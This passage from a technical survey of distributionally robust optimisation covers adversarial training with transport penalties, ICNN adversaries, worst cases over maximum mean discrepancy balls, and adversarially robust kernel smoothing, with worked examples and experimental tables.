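| 20 million synthetic images, 200 epochs | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 |
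| 20 million synthetic images, 2,400 epochs | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 |

Shared-budget accuracy rose for all five networks, and most for the two trained without additional data. Accuracy under the pointwise attack also rose for these two, but fell by between 1.4 and 3.1 points for the other three. All five lost some clean accuracy. After fine-tuning, the data-filtering network had about the same shared-budget accuracy as the networks trained with 20 million synthetic images had before fine-tuning, but its accuracy under the pointwise attack was still more than 8 points lower than theirs.

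These gains may not be due entirely to the shared budget, because each network is compared with its own starting point and not with a copy fine-tuned for equally long on pointwise attacks. Both attacks in the table are 20-step gradient attacks, and the attack by Le and colleagues shows how much a better search can lower shared-budget accuracy. Networks trained against one attack may also improve more under that attack than under others.

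### Perturbing many examples together

Fine-tuning of this kind specifies the radius and uses a first-order approximation to divide the budget. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, instead fix the weight of a squared-distance transport penalty, as in the Wasserstein robust method, but set it too low for the inner problem to be concave. Gradient ascent from each example may then stop at a poor local maximum. They reason that the maxima for different examples are related, because all the inner problems share the same loss and differ only in where the penalty is centred.

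An adversary's perturbations are not optimal if reassigning the perturbed points among the examples would reduce the total squared distance. Reassignment leaves the set of perturbed points unchanged, so the average loss stays the same while the transport penalty falls. A map that no reassignment can improve is called cyclically monotone. A map's Monge gap is the mean squared distance it moves the data, minus the smallest possible mean for the same final distribution. An adversary's total shortfall from the optimum is at least γ times this gap.

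Their example has two points in the plane and a loss with two peaks. Gradient ascent moves (−1, 1) to (2.17, 1.98) and (1, −1) to (−3.96, −2.00), for a total squared distance of about 36.6. Swapping the destinations reduces that distance to about 28.0 and leaves the total loss unchanged. On a line, gradient ascent with small enough steps never makes points cross in this way.

The first of their two methods, multi-start particle ascent, alternates two steps within a batch. It first assigns each example the perturbed point in the batch with the highest loss minus the penalty for transporting that example to the point. Several examples may share a point. It then moves all the points by gradient ascent. After several rounds and a final reassignment, it updates the network's parameters on the resulting points.

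In the running example with $\gamma=0.5$, gradient ascent moves the point 2 to 3 but leaves the point 0 in place, because its gradient there is zero. Reassignment then moves the point 0 to 3, which is already in the pool, because the move raises its loss by 9 for a penalty of 4.5. The first pair of destinations, 0 and 3, was already cyclically monotone, so comparing penalised losses can improve the adversary even when no transport is wasted. The paper proves that if the data come from a distribution with positive density everywhere, the method gets arbitrarily close to the optimum with a probability that tends to 1 as the batch grows. For images, which have thousands of dimensions, the necessary batch could be enormous.

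The second method trains a neural network to perturb all examples. By a theorem in convex analysis, a map is cyclically monotone exactly when its value at each point is a gradient of a convex function, or a subgradient where the function has a kink. The adversary is therefore the gradient of an input-convex neural network (ICNN), whose output is always a convex function of its input. The network's weights between layers are positive, its activation functions are convex and non-decreasing, and the input also enters each layer directly through weights of either sign. A convex quadratic term in the last layer adds flexibility. Training alternates several ascent steps on the adversary's weights with one descent step on the classifier. Unlike the reassignment method, this method produces a map that also applies to new examples.

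One of the baselines is Sinkhorn DRO, which adds an entropy term to the transport cost. The inner supremum becomes a soft maximum of the form

$$\tau\log\int\exp\!\Big(\frac{l(u)-\gamma\|u-x\|^2}{\tau}\Big)\,du,$$

up to a constant. As the temperature τ goes to zero, it approaches the ordinary supremum. The adversary sends $x$ to a whole distribution of points, with density proportional to the exponential. In the running example with $\gamma=5$ and $\tau=0.08$, the point 2 spreads over an approximately normal distribution with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 0.1. Sampling can reach several peaks of the loss, but it takes time. A related baseline, Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao DRO, samples in a different way.

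The main experiment trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5. The table gives accuracies in per cent and training times in seconds. The corrupted images contain noise, blur or weather effects at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected test set.

| Method | No attack | AutoAttack | CIFAR-10.1 | Corrupted images | Training time |
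|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.12 | 0.20 | 87.12 | 81.92 | – |
| Pointwise adversarial training | 90.05 | 50.26 | 80.28 | 79.89 | 659 |
| Separate gradient ascent with penalty | 90.08 | 48.86 | 80.27 | 79.20 | 1,320 |
| Sinkhorn DRO | 90.00 | 49.61 | 80.20 | 79.41 | 6,241 |
| Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao DRO | 91.03 | 50.37 | 81.24 | 81.10 | 6,396 |
| Unconstrained network as adversary | 89.46 | 44.27 | 80.01 | 77.26 | 11,051 |
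| Multi-start particle ascent | 91.39 | 54.47 | 82.23 | 83.23 | 3,612 |
| ICNN adversary | 91.41 | 57.71 | 82.56 | 82.77 | 4,037 |

The ICNN adversary gave the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, 7.5 points above pointwise adversarial training, but took about six times as long to train. Sinkhorn DRO took more than nine times as long as pointwise training and was slightly less accurate. The 13-point difference between the ICNN and the unconstrained network is the most direct evidence that the convex structure helps. The ICNN-trained classifier was only 0.4 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under a simple gradient attack. This makes it less likely that uninformative gradients caused the apparent robustness, although the paper's word "certifies" is too strong for a comparison of two attacks.

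The methods that were robust to attack were not robust to every distribution shift. On CIFAR-10.1, they all did at least 4.5 points worse than ordinary training. On corrupted images, both new methods had higher average accuracy than ordinary training, but only because they did better on the more severe corruptions.

Wasted transport can explain only part of the gains. If every image moves by less than half the distance to the nearest other image, each perturbed image stays closest to its own original, so no reassignment can save distance and the Monge gap is zero. The measured gaps were small. Separate gradient ascent had a gap of about 0.0008, compared with a squared length of 0.25 for a perturbation of length 0.5. A smaller gap also did not always go with greater robustness. Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao DRO had a gap seven times as large as separate gradient ascent but was more accurate under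 AutoAttack. The ICNN's advantage may come instead from learning one smooth map from many examples.

The absolute accuracies are also well below those of the strongest pointwise training. The RobustBench networks that Bai and colleagues tested in 2023 averaged 75.78% under AutoAttack with the same Euclidean limit, 18 points more than the ICNN-trained classifier. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues did not aim for a competitive training pipeline and suggest combining their adversaries with existing techniques. Their experiment compares adversaries within one training set-up and does not show whether the 7.5-point gain would persist in a much stronger one.

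They also trained policies to balance a pole on a cart, with an adversary that shifted the distribution of the pole's mass and length. The tests included heavier and shorter poles than any in training, as well as stronger gravity, which the adversary could not change. Over 1,000 trials per setting, the ICNN-trained policy kept the pole up longest on average in every setting, with multi-start particle ascent usually second. Reassigning perturbed points among examples is much more likely to help here than with images, because the adversary works in two dimensions, where the samples lie close together.

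## Worst cases over a maximum mean discrepancy ball

The Wasserstein dual separates into one maximisation per training example because a transport plan adds up the costs of individual moves. Costs do not add up in this way for the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If an adversary moves each data point $\xi_i$ to $u_i$, the squared distance is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac1{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\big[k(u_i,u_j)+k(\xi_i,\xi_j)-2k(u_i,\xi_j)\big].$$

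Because of the terms $k(u_i,u_j)$, how much moving one point changes the discrepancy depends on where all the other points go. So researchers have instead either bounded the worst case with the norm of the loss in the kernel's function space, the RKHS, or searched that space for the best majorant, which gives the exact value.

### A bound from the norm of the loss

In their 2019 paper, Staib and Jegelka prove that if the loss $l$ lies in the RKHS, then

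$$\sup_{\mathrm{MMD}(P,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_P[l]\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N l(\xi_i)+\varepsilon\|l\|_{\mathcal H}.$$

The reproducing property turns both expectations into inner products with mean embeddings, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality does the rest:

$$\mathbb E_P[l]-\mathbb E_{\hat P}[l]=\langle l,\mu_P-\mu_{\hat P}\rangle_{\mathcal H}\le\|l\|_{\mathcal H}\,\|\mu_P-\mu_{\hat P}\|_{\mathcal H}\le\varepsilon\|l\|_{\mathcal H}.$$

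Both inequalities hold with equality only if $\mu_P=\mu_{\hat P}+\varepsilon\,l/\|l\|_{\mathcal H}$. The function on the right always lies in the RKHS, but it need not be the mean embedding of a probability distribution. Take a Gaussian kernel of width 1, data at 0 and 2, and the loss $l(u)=k(3,u)$, a bump centred at 3 with norm 1. The average loss is 0.31, so the bound at radius 0.5 is 0.81. Attaining it would require the embedding $\tfrac12k(0,\cdot)+\tfrac12k(2,\cdot)+\tfrac12k(3,\cdot)$, whose weights sum to 1.5. No distribution has this embedding, so the true worst case is below 0.81. For other losses, some of the required weights may be negative.

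The penalty in this bound is the norm of the loss, whereas kernel methods usually penalise the norm of the model. These norms can behave very differently. In kernel ridge regression, for example, a model $f$ in the RKHS is fitted to a target function $h$ with loss $(f-h)^2$. This loss may not be in the RKHS, even if $h$ is.

Staib and Jegelka solve this for Gaussian kernels by using a narrower kernel for the MMD. Squaring a Gaussian kernel of width $s$ gives a Gaussian kernel of width $s/\sqrt2$. They prove that the product of two functions from the wider kernel's space lies in the narrower kernel's space, with

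$$\|fg\|_{s/\sqrt2}\le\|f\|_s\|g\|_s .$$

The norm of the loss is then at most $\|f^2\|_{s/\sqrt2}+\|h^2\|_{s/\sqrt2}+2\|f\|_s\|h\|_s$. Since $\|f^2\|_{s/\sqrt2}$ never exceeds $\|f\|_s^2$, penalising the norm of $f^2$ follows the bound more closely than the usual penalty on $\|f\|_s^2$. They compared the two penalties on a synthetic one-dimensional regression problem, once with 1,000 training points and little noise and once with 100 points and much more noise. With a well-chosen weight, the new penalty gave a lower population error in both cases, and it also appeared less sensitive to a weight that was too small.

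The bound does not apply to the running example, because the RKHS of a Gaussian kernel contains no nonzero polynomial, which rules out both $u^2$ and $u^2$ minus a constant. All functions in this space are infinitely differentiable, so it also excludes any loss with a kink, such as that of a typical ReLU network. Staib and Jegelka note that functions in the space can approximate such losses as closely as desired on a bounded domain, but the norms of the approximations may grow without limit.

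### Reweighting the training points

A different simplification is to let the adversary change only the weights of the training points. Write $\mathbf l$ for the vector of training losses, $K$ for the matrix with entries $k(\xi_i,\xi_j)$ and $\mathbf 1$ for the vector of ones. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough for all the optimal weights to stay non-negative, the worst case exceeds the average loss by exactly

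$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbf l^\top K^{-1}\mathbf l-\frac{(\mathbf l^\top K^{-1}\mathbf 1)^2}{\mathbf 1^\top K^{-1}\mathbf 1}} .$$

In the running example with $s=1$, moving a weight $v$ from the point 0 to the point 2 gives an MMD of about $1.315v$. A radius of 0.5 therefore allows a weight of 0.38 to move, which raises the expected loss to $4\times0.88=3.52$.

As the kernel narrows, $K$ approaches the identity matrix, and the penalty approaches $\varepsilon\sqrt N$ times the standard deviation of the training losses, which is the penalty that DRO with a χ² ball produces. The full MMD ball also contains distributions with mass at new points, so its worst case is at least as high. For this reason, Staib and Jegelka describe MMD DRO with a suitable kernel as a stronger regulariser than variance. They also point out that the reweighted version gives no guarantee on new data, because it is restricted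 to the training points, like the f-divergence balls from the first section.

### Exact duality for losses outside the RKHS

In *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Zhu and colleagues remove the requirement that the loss belong to the RKHS. They use a majorant $f_0+f$, where $f_0$ is a constant and $f$ lies in the RKHS, and prove that

$$\sup_{\mathrm{MMD}(P,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_P[l]=\min_{f_0\in\mathbb R,\;f\in\mathcal H}\Big\{f_0+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N f(\xi_i)+\varepsilon\|f\|_{\mathcal H}\;:\;f_0+f\ge l\text{ on }\mathcal X\Big\}.$$

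This is the majorant program from the section on supremal convolution, with a constant that adds nothing to the norm. The domain must be compact and the loss upper semicontinuous, but the loss need not be convex or have a known Lipschitz constant. If the loss is convex in the model parameters, minimising over them as well gives a convex program with infinitely many constraints.

Every majorant gives an upper bound, as the earlier section showed. To prove that the best one attains the worst case, Zhu and colleagues separate two convex sets with a hyperplane:

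1. For every non-negative measure $P$, of any total mass, record its total mass, its mean embedding and its integral of the loss. These triples form a convex cone.
2. Let $t$ be the worst-case expected loss, and choose a small $\delta>0$. Consider all triples $(1,\mu,t+\delta)$ with $\mu$ in the RKHS ball around $\mu_{\hat P}$. None of them belongs to the cone, since otherwise some distribution in the MMD ball would have an expected loss above $t$.
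3. A hyperplane separates the two sets. Its coefficients are a number $f_0$ for the mass, a function $f$ for the embedding and a number for the loss, which rescaling turns into −1.
4. Applied to a point mass at $u$, which belongs to the cone, the separation gives $f_0+f(u)-l(u)\ge0$. Hence $f_0+f$ is a majorant.
5. Applied to the other set, it gives $f_0+\langle f,\mu\rangle_{\mathcal H}\le t+\delta$ for every $\mu$ in the ball. The largest value of the left side is the dual objective, so this majorant's objective is at most $t+\delta$. Since $\delta$ can be as small as desired, the two sides of the duality formula are equal.

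The same proof works for any closed convex set of embeddings that satisfies a mild interior condition. If the set is the whole RKHS, the only $f$ with a finite objective is zero, and the program reduces to worst-case robust optimisation. With the kernel $(1+x^\top y)^2$ and a set containing only the embedding of the data, the adversary may choose any distribution with the same mean and second moments as the data. The theorem also covers this case, which is the kind of problem Scarf studied in 1958.

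Let $P^*$ be a worst-case distribution and $f_0+f$ an optimal majorant. Then

$$\mathbb E_{P^*}[l]\le\mathbb E_{P^*}[f_0+f]\le f_0+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N f(\xi_i)+\varepsilon\|f\|_{\mathcal H},$$

and duality makes the two ends equal. Equality in the first step means that the majorant touches the loss wherever $P^*$ has mass. Equality in the second means that, unless $f$ is zero, it is a positive multiple of $\mu_{P^*}-\mu_{\hat P}$. The majorant therefore has upward bumps where the adversary adds mass and downward bumps where the adversary removes it.

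In the running example with $s=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the worst-case expected loss is about 6.22. The adversary puts about 42% of the mass at 3 and 21% at −3, and leaves the rest near 0.15 and 1.7. The worst-case loss rises with the radius at a rate equal to the norm of $f$, which is about 8.3. For an order-1 Wasserstein ball with the same radius, the worst-case expected loss is 4.5. The worst-case distribution in that ball has no mass at −3, because moving mass there from 0 raises the loss by 3 per unit of distance, while moving it from 2 to 3 raises the loss by 5.

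### The constraint must hold between the data points

Requiring $f_0+f\ge l$ only at the training points leaves a finite program, but it can understate the worst-case loss, as a counterexample from Zhu and colleagues shows. The example has one data point, at 0, the loss $\max(0,|\theta+u|-1)$, a Gaussian kernel with $s=\sqrt2$, and a radius of $\sqrt{2-2/e}\approx1.12$. With the constraint only at 0, the solution is $\theta=0$, $f_0=0$ and $f=0$, and the computed worst-case loss is 0.

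Since $k(0,2)=1/e$, the point masses at 0 and 2 are $\sqrt{2-2/e}$ apart. The distribution with half its mass at each point is half that distance from the data, so it lies well inside the ball, and its expected loss at $\theta=0$ is 1/2. The worst case is even higher, because the point mass at 2 has a loss of 1 and lies on the boundary of the ball, which belongs to the ambiguity set.

If the constraint holds only at selected points, the program computes the worst case over the distributions in the ball that are supported on those points. For the running example, with $s=1$ and radius 0.5, this gives:

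| Points where the constraint holds | Reported worst case |
|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 3.52 |
| 0, 2 and 3 | 5.59 |
| −3, 0, 2 and 3 | 6.16 |
| The whole interval | 6.22 |

Using only the data points gives the reweighting value above. Each additional point raises this value or leaves it unchanged, but never pushes it above the true one. Here, adding two well-chosen points is enough to come close to the true value, but only because the loss is known to be highest at the ends of a short interval.

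Nemmour, Kremer and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Distributionally Robust Nonlinear Chance-Constrained Optimization with Finite-Sample Guarantee*, impose the constraint only at the samples and still derive a guarantee. They study chance constraints, which a decision may violate only with a small probability. Their guarantee concerns the distribution that generated the data, and not every distribution in the ball. If $g$ is a function that lies above the loss at every sample, the average of $l-g$ over the sample is at most zero. A concentration inequality then limits its expectation under the true distribution $P_0$. If the ball also contains $P_0$, the expected loss under $P_0$ is at most

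$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N g(\xi_i)+\varepsilon\|g\|_{\mathcal H}+M\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}N}$$

with high probability, where $M$ depends on the ranges of the functions and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. With 1,000 samples and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is about $0.08M$. The counterexample does not contradict this, because it places mass at 2, where the training distribution may have none.

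However, the proof has a gap because it uses a concentration inequality for a fixed function, although both $g$ and the decision depend on the same sample. Nemmour and colleagues remark that uniform convergence results could extend the guarantee to all decisions and majorants at once, which would close the gap but make the error term larger. Even then, the guarantee would cover sampling error and not an adversary who creates inputs unlike the training data.

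### Two ways to compute the worst case

The first algorithm that Zhu and colleagues propose chooses $M$ points $\zeta_1,\dots,\zeta_M$ in the domain and solves

$$\min_{\theta,f_0,f}\;f_0+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N f(\xi_i)+\varepsilon\|f\|_{\mathcal H}\quad\text{subject to}\quad l(\theta,\zeta_j)\le f_0+f(\zeta_j),\quad j=1,\dots,M.$$

The $M$ chosen points can be real data, a grid, or random perturbations of the training examples. The optimal $f$ is a weighted sum of kernel functions centred at the $N$ data points and the $M$ chosen points, so the search is over $N+M$ weights instead of an infinite-dimensional space. If the loss is convex in $\theta$, a standard convex solver can find the optimum.

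For a fixed model, one can also approximate the worst-case distribution directly. One method chooses non-negative weights for the points $\zeta_j$ to maximise the expected loss, which is a convex problem with one quadratic constraint for the MMD. Another moves the training points, as in ordinary adversarial training. With a Gaussian kernel, this second problem is not convex, but the original training points are always a feasible start. Both methods search only part of the ball, so they can underestimate the worst case.

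A grid works for a problem with one uncertain number, but not for images. Ten values for each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image would give $10^{784}$ points. Zhu and colleagues therefore propose a second algorithm, stochastic functional gradient DRO, which draws new points at every step. They replace the constraint at every point of the domain by a single constraint on an average,

$$\mathbb E_\zeta\big[\max\{0,\;l(\theta,\zeta)-f_0-f(\zeta)\}\big]\le0,$$

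where $\zeta$ comes from a distribution that can reach every part of the domain. For continuous functions the two constraints are equivalent, because a violation at one point implies violations in a small region around it, and that region has positive probability.

To keep $f$ manageable, the algorithm approximates it by $w^\top\hat\phi(u)$, where $\hat\phi$ is a list of random cosine functions and the norm of $f$ becomes the length of the vector $w$. Each step then does the following:

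1. Draw a batch of training examples and a batch of points $\zeta$ from the domain.
2. Estimate the objective and the average violation of the constraint.
3. Update $\theta$, $f_0$ and $w$ by a stochastic gradient method for constrained problems. The method used in the experiments takes a step to reduce the violation if it is too large, and otherwise a step to reduce the objective.

The model parameters $\theta$ appear only in the constraint, so the network learns only from sampled points where its loss exceeds the current majorant. The training examples affect the network through $f_0$ and $f$. Steps that reduce the objective lower the majorant around the data, which creates new violations that updates to $\theta$ then correct.

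This algorithm can train neural networks, but it can miss rare violations. In a high-dimensional box, uniformly random points almost never come close to the most harmful perturbation, so the estimated average violation may be tiny even when some point has a loss far above the majorant. Adversarial training finds such points by following the gradient of the loss, which this algorithm does not do.

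Zhu and colleagues also derive an unconstrained version that adds the average violation to the objective with a large weight. In their least-squares test, it performed about as well as the constrained program.

### What the ball contains

The table above shows that an MMD ball allows larger changes than a Wasserstein ball of the same radius, and a comparison with the pointwise adversary explains why. By the closed formula from the first section, two point masses a distance $\delta$ apart have an MMD of at most $\delta/s$. The triangle inequality then implies that moving every data point by at most $\delta$ gives a distribution within MMD $\delta/s$ of the original. An MMD ball of radius $\delta/s$ therefore contains every distribution that a pointwise adversary with limit $\delta$ can produce. Applying the same inequality to each part of a transport plan shows that the ball also contains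 the order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius $\delta$.

No such inclusion holds in the other direction, because moving a share $m$ of the mass gives a distribution within a maximum mean discrepancy of $\sqrt2\,m$ of the original, however far the mass moves. At a radius of 0.5, the adversary can move 35% of the data anywhere in the domain. In classification, if the domain includes images with wrong labels, the adversary can replace 35% of the data with examples that the classifier gets wrong, so every classifier has a worst-case error of at least 35%. A radius of 0.014 reduces this share to about 1%, but the ball is then guaranteed to contain a shift of all the data only up to a distance of $0.014s$.

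In the running example with $s=1$, moving both points by at most 0.5 gives a distribution whose MMD from the original is at most 0.485, the MMD between two point masses 0.5 apart. Moving all the mass at 2 to 3 gives an MMD of only 0.444, because only half the total mass moves. A ball of radius 0.485, large enough by the general bound to cover the pointwise adversary, therefore allows an expected loss of at least 4.5, compared with 3.25 for that adversary.

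The radius could be reduced from 0.485 to 0.262 and the ball would still include the pointwise adversary's best moves, from 0 to 0.5 and from 2 to 2.5. Even this smaller ball allows an expected loss of 4.18, which is reached by moving small amounts of mass from both data points to −3 and 3.

Choosing a different kernel width does not solve the problem. The following table gives, for three widths, a radius that covers every shift of these two points by up to 0.5, and the resulting worst case:

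| Kernel width $s$ | Radius | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 0.405 | 5.4 |
| 15 | 0.033 | 9.0 |

With the narrow kernel, moving a point by 0.5 already raises the MMD almost as much as any move can, so sending the two points to −3 and 3 gives practically the same MMD as moving each by 0.5. With the wide kernel, the MMD depends mostly on the difference in means. The distribution with a third of its mass at −3 and two thirds at 3 has the same mean as the data, so its MMD from the data is only 0.026. In both cases the worst expected loss equals the maximum loss over the domain, to the precision shown.

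An MMD ball models contamination, where a small share of the data comes from an unrelated source, better than it models an attacker who can alter each input only slightly. Such an attacker cannot produce most of the distributions that make the ball pessimistic. Restricting the domain to small neighbourhoods of the training points excludes these distributions, but the neighbourhoods then impose the per-input limit, and the MMD ball only limits how much of the data can move to the worst places within them.

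### Least squares and handwritten digits

Zhu and colleagues tested the discretised program on a least-squares problem with loss $\|A(\xi)\theta-b\|^2$. The 10 × 10 matrix is $A(\xi)=A_0+\xi A_1$, where $\xi$ is an uncertain number between −1 and 1. They drew ten training values of $\xi$ uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5 and widened this interval for the test data by a factor of $1+\Delta$, with $\Delta$ between 0 and 4. They compared the program with empirical risk minimisation and worst-case robust optimisation over ten trials, each with 500 test samples.

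As the test interval widened, the loss of empirical risk minimisation rose quickly. Worst-case robust optimisation was the most stable but performed worse than necessary under small shifts, and Kernel DRO lay between the two. In a separate run with five training values, the optimal majorant touched the loss at the points where the computed worst-case distribution had mass, as the theory predicts. A version that imposed the constraint only at the training values still did better than empirical risk minimisation. It certifies nothing, but its norm penalty works as a regulariser.

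They also checked the upper bound on the loss. The MMD between the training and test data passed the radius of 0.5 at about $\Delta=1.5$, and the test loss began to exceed the bound at about the same point. This fits the theory, but the test is not clean, because once $\Delta$ is above 1, some test values lie outside the interval from −1 to 1, where the program did not constrain the majorant. The guarantee had therefore stopped applying before the MMD reached 0.5.

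The second test used a network with two hidden layers of 64 units to distinguish zeros from ones in MNIST. The stochastic algorithm used 500 random features, a radius of 0.5 and 3,000 uniformly drawn domain points per step. Zhu and colleagues trained five networks with each of three methods and measured their errors on 500 test images under projected gradient attacks of increasing strength. Ordinary training gave low error on clean images, but its error rose quickly under attack. Adversarial training with projected gradients was the most robust under strong attacks and the least accurate on clean images. Kernel DRO was more robust than ordinary training and lost little accuracy on clean images.

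These results do not show how much the MMD ball contributed. The domain consisted only of boxes around the training images, within which each pixel could change by at most 0.5, so the perturbation of each input was limited, as in adversarial training. That limit is very large for pixel values between 0 and 1, since it allows any image to become uniformly grey, whichever digit it showed. Testing several MMD radii with the same boxes, or comparing the method with training on random points from the boxes without an MMD constraint, would have separated the effect of the ball from that of the boxes. Zhu and colleagues intended the experiments as demonstrations and did not claim better performance than other methods.

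### Later uses of MMD balls

Most later work applies the duality theorem to decisions with a small number of uncertain quantities. Nemmour and colleagues tested their method on a portfolio of three investments that had to keep a measure of tail risk below a limit. The version without an ambiguity set exceeded this limit at every sample size they tried, while both MMD versions stayed within it with 100 samples or more. In a control problem with a non-convex safety constraint, their method also kept 30 simulated trajectories mostly within the permitted region.

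Romao, Hota and Abate (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimal and Safe Control of Stochastic Systems*, use a separate ball for each combination of state and action. Each ball is centred on an estimate of the mean embedding of the next state, so the uncertainty can vary with the state and action. They prove that some optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, and they test the method on temperature control. They remark that kernel DRO had received little attention until then.

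Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, centre the ball on an average of fitted models instead of the raw data. They fit a parametric model to many random reweightings of the data, each time choosing the parameters that give the smallest MMD. This helps when the data contain outliers. In an example with a normal model and 20% outliers, the true distribution had an MMD of 0.55 from the centre, and an implausible alternative had 0.65. With a standard Bayesian centre and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the true distribution was at 0.38 and the alternative at 0.18, so any ball that contained the truth also contained the alternative. The method outperformed other Bayesian and data-centred DRO methods on ordering and portfolio problems with misspecified models.

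Two other papers also use sets defined in an RKHS. *Robust MCVaR Portfolio Optimization with Ellipsoidal Support* (2025) uses a conic program to choose investments, with an adversary that reweights a finite list of possible returns. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (2026) uses the duality theorem of Zhu and colleagues to rewrite its min-max problem.

A search of the 2025 and 2026 literature found no method that trains a deep network against attacks by minimising the worst-case loss over an MMD ball. The closest result was *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025), a defence that compares an MMD statistic with a threshold. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under an adaptive attack with a per-pixel limit of 8/255 was about 67% for thresholds from 0.05 to 0.7. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, accuracy was 53.75% at a threshold of 0.025 but 0.46% at 0.03. The threshold is a detection setting,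 not the radius of an ambiguity set, so these accuracies are not evidence for or against MMD-based DRO.

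## Adversarially robust kernel smoothing

Solving the exact program for an MMD ball requires searching for a majorant, a function that stays above the loss at every point of the domain. In their 2022 paper on adversarially robust kernel smoothing (ARKS), Zhu and colleagues instead write down a majorant directly, by changing one operation in kernel smoothing, an old statistical technique.

### From an integral to a supremum

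Kernel smoothing replaces the value of a function at each point by a weighted average of its values nearby:

$$x\;\mapsto\;\int l(u)\,k(u,x)\,du .$$

The kernel $k(u,x)$ gives the weights, which are largest at $u=x$. If $k$ is the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-(u-x)^2/\sigma)$, scaled so that the weights integrate to 1, the smoothed loss is the expected loss after adding normal noise of variance $\sigma/2$ to the input. Training on this loss prepares a model for random perturbations.

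Smoothing alone can be a strong method. *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (2026) compares smoothed versions of the sample average with a DRO method on a newsvendor problem and an inventory problem. The smoothed versions were competitive on new data, and the DRO method did moderately better on average in several configurations.

But a smoothed loss does not bound the original one. On the whole line, the loss $9-u^2$ becomes $9-x^2-\sigma/2$, which is too low everywhere, because averaging flattens peaks and an adversary looks for peaks. ARKS therefore replaces the integral with a supremum, which gives the k-transform:

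$$l^k(x)=\sup_{u\in\mathcal X}\,l(u)\,k(u,x),\qquad k(u,x)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{c(u,x)}{\sigma}\Big).$$

Here $c$ is a transport cost and the bandwidth σ controls how quickly the kernel falls with distance. Training minimises the average of the k-transform over the data,

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sup_{u\in\mathcal X}\,l(\theta,u)\,k(u,\xi_i).$$

The adversary may move a data point anywhere, but the loss at the new position counts only in proportion to the kernel.

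In the running example, take $c(u,x)=(u-x)^2$ and $\sigma=1$. For the data point 0, the adversary maximises $u^2e^{-u^2}$, which reaches its maximum of $1/e\approx0.37$ at $u=\pm1$. For the data point 2, the maximum is at $u=1+\sqrt2\approx2.41$, where the kernel weights the loss of 5.83 by about 0.84, giving 4.91. The objective is the average of the two values, $(0.37+4.91)/2\approx2.64$.

The k-transform is a majorant of the loss because the supremum includes $u=x$, where the kernel equals 1. This holds even for negative losses, but the method needs a nonnegative loss. If the loss were −1 everywhere, the adversary could bring the product close to zero by moving $u$ far from $x$, even though the loss is no higher there.

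Nothing so far requires the kernel to be positive definite. For example, a kernel that is 1 up to a distance of ε and 0 beyond it isn't positive definite, but with it the k-transform is the largest loss within ε of $x$, and ARKS becomes ordinary adversarial training. Setting the kernel to zero between points with different labels keeps the adversary from changing a label.

### What the bandwidth does

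Increasing σ raises the kernel at every distance, so the objective never decreases. Suppose the domain is bounded and the loss is continuous. As $\sigma\to0$, the kernel tends to 0 everywhere except at $u=x$, so $l^k(x)$ tends to $l(x)$ and the objective tends to the average loss. As $\sigma\to\infty$, the kernel tends to 1 on the entire domain, so both $l^k(x)$ and the objective tend to the largest loss on the domain.

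| Bandwidth σ | Point 0 moves to | Point 2 moves to | ARKS objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±0.32 | 2.05 | 2.07 |
| 1 | ±1 | 2.41 | 2.64 |
| 3 | ±1.73 | 3 | 3.78 |
| 10 | ±3 | 3 | 5.90 |
| 100 | ±3 | 3 | 8.57 |

The limits are 2, the value for empirical risk minimisation, and 9, the value for worst-case robust optimisation. Like the transport penalty γ in the Wasserstein robust method (WRM), σ fixes a trade-off, which then determines the distances, so the values between the limits are not worst-case expected losses over a ball of a stated radius.

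### An envelope of the log-loss

Taking logarithms turns the product into a difference:

$$\log l^k(x)=\sup_{u\in\mathcal X}\Big[\log l(u)-\frac{c(u,x)}{\sigma}\Big].$$

This is the supremal convolution of the log-loss, with the transport cost weighted by $1/\sigma$. When that cost is the squared distance, the k-transform is therefore the exponential of a Moreau envelope.

The logarithm also connects ARKS to the soft maximum in Sinkhorn DRO. With the log-loss in place of the loss, that soft maximum at temperature τ is

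$$\tau\log\int\exp\!\Big(\frac{\log l(u)-c(u,x)/\sigma}{\tau}\Big)du .$$

At temperature $\tau=1$, the integrand is $l(u)k(u,x)$, so the expression is the logarithm of the ordinary kernel-smoothing integral. As $\tau$ goes to zero, the expression tends to the logarithm of the k-transform used in ARKS.

The adversary in ARKS responds to relative increases in loss, whereas the one in WRM responds to absolute increases. With squared distance, a maximiser inside the domain satisfies

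$$u-x=\frac{\sigma\,\nabla l(u)}{2\,l(u)}\quad\text{in ARKS, and}\quad u-x=\frac{\nabla l(u)}{2\gamma}\quad\text{in WRM.}$$

Doubling the loss therefore doesn't change how the ARKS adversary moves points, whereas in WRM it has the same effect as halving $\gamma$. In the running example, WRM with $\gamma>1$ never moves the point 0, where the loss is flat, but ARKS moves it further than it moves the point 2, because any increase from a loss of zero is infinitely large in relative terms.

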